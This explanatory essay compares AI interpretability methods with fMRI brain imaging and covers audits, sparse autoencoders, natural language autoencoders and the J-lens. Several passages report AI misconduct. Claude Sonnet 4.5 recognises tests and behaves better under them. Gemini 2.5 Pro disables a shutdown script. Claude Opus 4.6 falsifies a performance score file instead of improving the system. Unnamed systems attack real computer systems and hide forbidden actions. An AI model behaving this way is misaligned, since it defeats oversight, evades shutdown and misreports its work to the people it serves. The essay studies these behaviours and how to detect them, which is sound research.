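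Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, made a similar distinction in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said that sparse autoencoders are rather good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than simpler methods for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. This fits the auditing game, where the problem was to come up with the right suspicion. Investigators still have to confirm a suspicion by other means, as with many screening tests in medicine.

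### An audit before release

Later in 2025 Anthropic used interpretability in a pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

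Jack Lindsey, first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, led the team that worked on the problem. According to Nanda, the researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other telling it that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction associated with being tested. When they steered the model away from that direction during the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

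This is probably the best case for the practical value of looking inside models, since the ordinary test had stopped working and an intervention partly repaired it. The researchers changed the model's activations and then watched what it did, so the diagnosis still came from behaviour, not from reading a hidden tendency off the activations. That doesn't much resemble a brain scan, and is closer to a cardiologist putting a patient on a treadmill before taking a reading.

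The 8% also needs care because it measures bad behaviour under altered conditions, not how often the unaltered model would behave badly outside a test. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is showing that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test. The method was also very simple. It used a direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better here despite years of work on them.

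### Are models too complex to diagnose?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott had argued a few months earlier that the whole programme was a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published about three weeks after Amodei's essay, they described AI models as complex systems like the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. People cannot fully explain their own choices either. A driver, for example, may not be able to say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

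Their most precise argument is about compression. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can use has to fit in perhaps a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

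Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed in one 2020 study when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. From these findings and the results for sparse autoencoders, Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from a decade of interpretability were close to zero.

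The compression argument is strong against Amodei's promise to "fully reveal" a model but weaker against a check-up, because a test for one condition doesn't have to explain everything else. Radiologists find tumours without a theory of how the brain produces speech. The point about rare cases still applies to a check-up, because a hidden goal might affect behaviour only in unusual circumstances, and a summary of what the model normally does would omit it.

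Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. They suggest that Amodei's own MRI analogy supports this. MRI can show which areas of the brain go with certain ideas and tasks, but nobody can use it to follow a thought from neuron to neuron. The later audit of Sonnet 4.5 partly supports their approach, because it used a direction found by contrasting two prompts, which is much closer to representation engineering than to tracing circuits. But the audit also counts against their claim about returns, at least if interpretability includes such methods.

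Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, answers several sceptical arguments of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Potts also lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image classifiers to build one that led the field.

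On safety, Potts concedes most of the point, using the example of GPT-4o, which at one stage became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. In August 2025 Potts still had no success story to cite, and said that anyone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk should rely in the near term on large amounts of adversarial testing. Potts would also invest in interpretability because behavioural tests will eventually fail, and one has since failed with Sonnet 4.5.

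Nick Cammarata, who was on the team behind *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a more optimistic reply in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main job for roughly 90% of neurons, though the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researchers include. Cammarata offers the idea as a working hypothesis. OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

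If Cammarata is right, the compression argument is somewhat weaker, because researchers could study the network itself without first training a second one to untangle it. A diagnosis would still be some way off, because a list of what each neuron responds to describes the network's structure. Researchers would still have to work out which combinations amount to a hidden goal and test their conclusions on models where the answer is known.

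### From full explanation to practical work

By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had given up complete explanation as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In December the team announced its turn to "pragmatic interpretability". It was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. The errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions showed no sign of going away, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Existing methods also worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools.

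Google DeepMind's researchers now start with a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning instead of using the equivalent of a brain scan, and it suggested that conflicting instructions were causing the behaviour. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning, which is like asking the patient, was enough in this case, although Amodei had good reasons not to depend on it.

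The change also affects what counts as success. People expect a check-up to give a clean bill of health, which for a model would mean reverse-engineering it so fully that researchers can be sure it contains no deception. Nanda considers that goal too narrow and would rather help establish, after a model has done something suspicious, whether it was malicious or confused.

Some researchers think this gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that demanding a payoff within ten years might have stopped them. The team accepts that some researchers should pursue open-ended work but thinks the field already has plenty of it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a split between a pragmatic camp and an ambitious one, which Leo Gao argues for, and concludes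 that each has missed something.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models' thinking at other levels of detail.

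Part of the reason is that it has become harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also have real incidents to explain. Lindsey mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When Amodei wrote in 2025, there was still no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in fully realistic settings. The team now concentrates on finding the causes of such behaviour and on monitoring activations for misconduct that a model doesn't mention.

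Explaining an incident avoids the screening problem, because investigators start with a model they know did something wrong. Monitoring makes the problem worse. Suppose a monitor checks a million replies, ten of which conceal misconduct, and it catches nine of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Only nine of its roughly 1,009 alarms would be real. Unlike with a scan for dormant goals, though, investigators can often check whether an alarm was right by looking at what the model did next.

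## Brain imaging in the news: an earlier case of oversold pictures

Journalists have been writing about functional MRI since the mid-1990s, so we have a much longer record of how the public responds to brain scans than to interpretability research. Critics complained that coloured pictures of the brain misled readers, and psychologists tested this in experiments. Neuroscientists also found serious errors in their own methods, and researchers have since found similar errors in work on neural networks.

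### From blood oxygen to a coloured map

Functional MRI can detect the extra oxygen-rich blood that reaches active parts of the brain because haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it binds oxygen. Software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal for each. A brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels at a resolution of three millimetres, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

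Researchers looking for the brain areas involved in arithmetic might scan volunteers while they add pairs of numbers, and again while they only read the numbers. Software then tests whether the signal in each voxel differed between the two tasks by more than chance would explain. It colours the voxels that pass a threshold and lays the colours over an ordinary picture of the brain.

A bright patch therefore means that the signal there differed between two tasks. The grey areas were active too. A different comparison task or threshold could make the patch grow, shrink or disappear. Scientific American pointed out that the map can also miss a small group of neurons that draws little blood but may do work as important as a larger group's. Researchers also have to choose how to correct for head movement, noise and differences between people's brains before they can produce a picture.

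*Neuroethics and fMRI* describes the basic step in fMRI research as correlating a mental phenomenon with a blood-based measure. Researchers then often present that correlation as an anatomical map. Newspaper readers see only the map, which looks like a photograph of a brain with one part lit up. If the caption mentions love or fear, they can easily mistake the map for a photograph of the feeling itself.

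### Neuro-realism in the press

In 2005 Eric Racine, Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes coined the word "neuro-realism" for coverage in which a brain scan makes something seem "uncritically real, objective or effective". Bownds (2007) repeats one of their examples, a *Boston Globe* article headlined "Fat Really Does Bring Pleasure", about how high-fat foods activate reward centres in the brain. The scan was evidence about how the brain produces the pleasure, but the headline presented it as proof that the pleasure exists, which people already knew from eating fatty food.

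The mistake matters more in medicine. Boing Boing (2010) quotes a *Washington Post* article reporting that brain imaging had shown acupuncture patients' perception of pain relief to be "accurate" rather than an illusion. Another article called a scan "visual proof" that acupuncture works. But a patient who feels less pain has less pain, whatever a scanner detects. Doctors would want to know whether acupuncture works better than a convincing sham treatment, which scans of acupuncture patients can't show without a comparison group.

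Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes examined how typical such coverage was in *Brain Imaging: A Decade of Coverage in the Print Media*, which analysed 132 English-language articles from 1994 to 2004. Two-thirds did not explain how functional MRI works, and only 14% mentioned any limitation of the technology. The researchers classed 79% as uncritical, a category that included neutral articles as well as optimistic ones. About a third of the articles in general newspapers and magazines raised a scientific or ethical concern, compared with 9% in specialised science and medical titles.

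Later work suggests that journalists were not always so credulous. *Resisting the Revelatory Scanner*, which analysed mainly British reports, found more varied treatment of brain imaging than the earlier studies had. *Mapping The Coverage Of Neuroimaging Research* found that more sensational research papers attracted more press coverage but also more criticism from other scientists.

### Do brain pictures persuade people?

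Counting articles doesn't show what readers believed. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with only text. The articles contained deliberately bad reasoning, such as the claim that watching television improves maths skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe.

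The students rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense, and gave slightly higher ratings to articles with a brain image. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

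In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article called "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", either with or without a picture of a brain that added no information to the text. Those who saw the picture agreed more strongly that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector, with an effect size of 0.40.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) wanted to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, they report running versions of the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people, including students, members of the public and paid online participants. When they pooled their results with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, compared with about a quarter of a point in the original experiment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.14, so the true effect could be zero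 and is very unlikely to be large.

Martha Farah and Cayce Hook also found that people did not overvalue brain scans, in three experiments with 988 people that used scans, bar charts and photographs, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reported. Meanwhile, other academics who worried that brain images impressed the public too easily had put too much trust in a few small experiments and exaggerated the original finding. Michael and colleagues quote an education journal which stated that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe a claim, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

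The persuasive effect of written neuroscience has held up better than that of brain pictures. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions of each also included irrelevant information about the brain. The study had three experiments, the first with 81 novices, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but this information raised their ratings of the good ones little or not at all.

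Michael and colleagues repeated this study five times, with 797 people. Across these repeats and the original study, irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction with bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). This effect is roughly four times that of the picture, relative to how much people's ratings varied.

The two effects are hard to compare directly because the BBC article already discussed the brain, so its text may have largely persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues separated the effects of text and pictures by giving people explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience text, or with the same kind of text plus a picture. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that the text raised ratings and the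 picture didn't raise them further. In their own experiment with 322 people, Weisberg and colleagues found that longer explanations were also more satisfying. Length doesn't fully explain the effect of neuroscience, which persists in studies that control for it.

Across 60 experiments from 28 publications, the average effect of adding neuroscience is about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect is stronger for text than for pictures, and stronger for how satisfied people feel or how well they think they understand than for whether an argument convinces them or how they would vote on a jury. Some studies that found no effect have probably gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

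Pictures may still matter when people have something to compare them with, though newspaper readers rarely get such a comparison. Schweitzer and colleagues found in 2013 that a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation if participants had first seen a version without one, but made no difference if they saw the image first. This may help explain the results of McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, in which each student saw several kinds of article.

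So the original worry was partly right. Irrelevant talk about the brain makes poor explanations of human behaviour somewhat more satisfying to non-experts, but there is little evidence that a picture on its own changes what people believe. None of these participants were reading about AI, but if the results carry over, a phrase like "brain scan" deserves more suspicion than a colourful diagram of a model's features.

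### Errors inside the laboratory

Researchers made mistakes with the pictures too. In *Growing Pain for fMRI*, Steven Petersen, a veteran of brain imaging, says that producing pictures is "really, really easy" but doing the experiments right is "really, really hard".

The article about television and maths contains an error called reverse inference, which Russell Poldrack analysed in 2006. A typical experiment shows that a mental process activates a region of the brain. Reverse inference means concluding from activity in that region that the process is taking place. This would be safe if each region took part in only one process, but most take part in many.

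The base rate matters here, as it does in a scan for hidden goals. If a region is active in 60% of tasks that frighten people and 30% of tasks that don't, seeing it active doubles the odds that a volunteer is afraid. But if fear was very unlikely beforehand, it is still unlikely after the scan.

A second problem comes from testing so many voxels at once. Early studies often counted a voxel as active if chance would produce such a strong result only one time in a thousand. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that an experiment may involve more than 100,000 tests, so at that threshold chance alone could make up to 100 voxels appear active.

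In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recounts that a standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The remedy, which statisticians already knew, was to set a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

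But these corrections can also fail. Signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so researchers often look for clusters of active voxels instead of judging each voxel alone. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this approach on scans of people who were only resting. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any task activity they found was a false positive. False positives should have appeared in 5% of analyses, but with some common software and settings the rate reached 70%.

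The failure was narrower than that figure suggests. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory* notes that Eklund's team had found tests based on peak height to be sound. By its account, the usual cluster tests failed only when researchers used a lenient threshold to decide which voxels could join a cluster. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample their scans. Eklund's team addressed various criticisms in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018). Most brain-imaging results held up, but the episode showed how a default setting in popular software could mislead many laboratories at once.

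### A chip that engineers fully understand

Sound statistics would still not help if the methods were wrong for the question. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the type of processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record all its activity and disable any part.

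They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers had designed the chip. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not others. These transistors do simple jobs, like helping to add numbers, that happened to be needed to start one game but not another. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

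Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as functional MRI does for the brain, they got rhythms that resembled real brain signals but revealed little about the computation. A technique for inferring how regions influence one another identified some connections correctly but missed others. Another technique did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but knowing about them is far from enough to explain how the chip computes.

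Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data is not enough for understanding. They warned against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, which is far messier. A processor is a closer match for a language model, since researchers can record and alter everything in both. The chip is a good counterexample when people assume that this access makes a model easy to understand.

Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation instead of running a game, which requires many operations at once. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this by choosing their prompts, as in the test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 sums.

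### Dead salmon in neural networks

For their own version of the salmon, Méloux and colleagues use a neural network with random parameters. Nobody has trained the network, so it contains no learned method for the task, and a technique that "discovers" one has raised a false alarm. They collect examples from across the field:

- Saliency maps can look just as sensible on a randomised network, a weakness that Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed out.
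- Probes can recover information from random networks with high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in language models that nobody has trained.
- Searches for circuits in small random networks turn up explanations, often several that contradict one another.
- Causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match a network to a proposed algorithm, can also succeed on random networks.

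Random networks can pass these tests partly because they preserve much of their input. They work a little like a code that replaces every word with a random but fixed string of symbols. A person who read enough film reviews in this code, labelled as good or bad, could learn which strings go with bad reviews, even though the code has nothing to do with films.

Comparing a method's results with random guessing therefore doesn't show what the network has learned. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing them with results from random copies of the network. A researcher gives the explanation of the trained network a score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then randomises the network $B$ times, applies the same method to each copy and counts how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

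$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, if none scores as well as the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

They tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google, using probes that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Probes at every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. In a second test, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, but much of it is already present in the words and doesn't come from BERT's later processing.

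Some findings survive a comparison with random layers. In a small model called Pythia-160m, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names. The vectors entering the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after random layers had processed them. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they do seem to encode geography, but the gain is much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

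Méloux and colleagues consider this test easy to pass. Even in a trained network, several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. In their small example, the input is either 0 or 1, two internal units called A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it, but in this network either A or B alone reproduces the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

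A better intervention does help. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the correct one, which includes both. Large networks contain many parallel routes like these, perhaps including Claude's two routes from Dallas to Austin.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which comparisons they made, how uncertain the result is and which other explanations would fit. They exempt exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with ideas. Some researchers would prefer to wait for better methods, but Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far have been statistical fixes under other names. The extra work is also modest, because several of the comparisons they suggest need at most one extra run of the model.

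### What full access changes

Interpretability researchers are much better placed than brain imagers to correct these errors. They can read individual activations, while a voxel combines the activity of a great many nerve cells. Neuroscientists can study people with brain injuries or stimulate part of the brain, but they have no equivalent of the test that swapped Texas for California. Such a test protects well against reverse inference, because changing a mislabeled feature will often fail to change the output in the expected way.

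Researchers can also create a control like the dead salmon for each experiment on a neural network. A few lines of code produce a copy with exactly the same architecture but random weights. Bennett used a salmon because a neuroscientist can't scramble the connections in a volunteer's brain and leave everything else the same.

The statistical problem is worse for AI in one respect, though. If a researcher searched Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million features for one that matched a concept, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match for each, about 30,000 would match by accident. Anyone who looks for a "deception" feature with only a few example prompts will probably find one. Researchers can guard against this by checking the match on new prompts, which takes very little time or money, whereas brain imagers have to recruit and scan more volunteers.

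Statisticians had long known how to correct for multiple tests when Bennett scanned the salmon. Yet 41% of 241 brain-imaging studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction, according to a survey that *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites.

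## Reading thoughts: what the tools recover and what a thought is

Anthropic has told the public three times that it is reading its model's thoughts. In March 2025, it introduced its "AI microscope" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. In May 2026, it published the post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". In July 2026, it published *A global workspace in language models*, about a method for seeing "what Claude is thinking but not saying".

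The word "thought" can mean at least four things here. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to pack for a trip to Bergen. In the first sense, the model has a thought of rain if a researcher can tell from a pattern in its activations that rain is involved. In the second, the pattern causes the model to recommend an umbrella. In the third, the model believes that Bergen is rainy and relies on this belief whenever it matters. In the fourth, the model consciously experiences the thought of rain. A researcher could prove that the pattern causes the recommendation without showing that the model believes or experiences anything.

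### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of features, while a natural language autoencoder rewrites it as a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from copies of the model they were studying. They run text through the original model and save an activation vector $h$ from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. One copy, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of a word and writes a description, $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error,

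$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$, would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

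This score doesn't reward true statements, or even readable ones. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Later training penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), the prompt for those summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. The verbalizer's descriptions read like an inner monologue partly because it was trained on summaries that did.

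The two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean a more truthful description. Researchers can catch an invented source by checking the passage, but they have no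 similar way to check a description of what the model was planning.

Researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two vectors. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

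The edit included the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's standing instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering the model with this edit made odd answers much more common. The description had apparently captured something about the reward that helped determine the answer.

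The method has also produced a correct lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model wrote anything, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

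### The words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find what a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Imagine nudging the activation vector at layer $\ell$ very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector, both at that point in the text and at later points. A matrix called the Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final vector responds to each number in the earlier one. It varies from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

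$$J_\ell = \text{average of }\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and the average covers all such pairs in all prompts. On a single prompt, an activation might make "spider" more likely for a reason specific to that prompt. If it does so on average across a thousand prompts, it is closer to a general tendency to mention spiders.

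To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The function norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the most probable tokens.

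The same calculation gives each word its own activation pattern. The "J-space" in Anthropic's publicity is everything a model can represent by combining a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for only a small share of the model's activity, and it emerged in training without anyone designing it.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, reached the top of the list at successively later layers. A list like this is good evidence of a decodable representation, but it doesn't show that the model used 21 to get 42.

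### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the patterns affect the answer by exchanging one for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens finds "spider" in its middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the spider and ant patterns each activation contained and swapped the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would end up with 1 of spider and 5 of ant, and the rest of it would stay the same. The model's answer changed to "6".

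The J-lens selects patterns for their effect on words, so it makes sense that changing a pattern can change what the model writes. But the model also used the substituted animal to work out a different number, which is more interesting. Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

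Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the swap did not work just by inserting a trace of "8" already present in the spider pattern. The researchers also built representations of the middle steps without using the J-lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part, even though the outside part was much larger.

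The public post's most prominent example is a single swap of France for China that changed the model's answers from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. Anthropic explains that these computations all read from one shared representation, and in this example they probably do. In the paper, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The post leaves out these figures, so a reader could easily take the France example as typical.

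Removing the patterns had a more selective effect. At each point in the text, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens patterns, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a passage, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a text about as well as before. But with the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and sonnets than the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

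Anthropic published responses it had invited from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, found the evidence for some kind of "working memory" inside the model compelling. Nanda and two colleagues also tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They replicated the central findings, though several effects were weaker, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On questions with a middle step, inserting the new answer directly worked better than swapping the step, so the swap may have been introducing the answer itself. Nanda thinks their questions may have been too easy, and that the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model.

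The J-lens also misses a lot. It can show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hidden text meant to hijack a model) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. A plan with no one-word name might not show up at all. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or something they are failing to recognise. The lists also have no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that spiders have eight legs or that somebody has just asked whether they do.

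### How two words become an intention

The missing grammar matters most when researchers use the J-lens to look for misconduct. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of improving the system. "Realistic" ranked highly in the J-lens list in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" ranked highly as it typed the false values.

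In the public post, Anthropic writes that the J-lens "reveals its intentions", and that "realistic" probably reflects an intent to make the fake data look plausible. That is a sensible guess, but the lens found two words at different points in the text. A person inferred that the model was doing the manipulating and that it wanted the numbers to look realistic in order to fool someone. The same two words would fit a model that had represented its edit as manipulation and the new score as not very realistic. Programmers also use "data manipulation" for honest work.

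The guess rests mostly on the file, which shows that the model falsified the score and so makes a sinister reading of "realistic" more likely than an innocent one. The J-lens would therefore be less informative about a model that hadn't yet done anything wrong. Inferring a purpose from an active word also runs into the problem of reverse inference, which neuroscientists know from brain scans. A direct test would be to remove the "realistic" pattern and see whether the model chose less plausible numbers.

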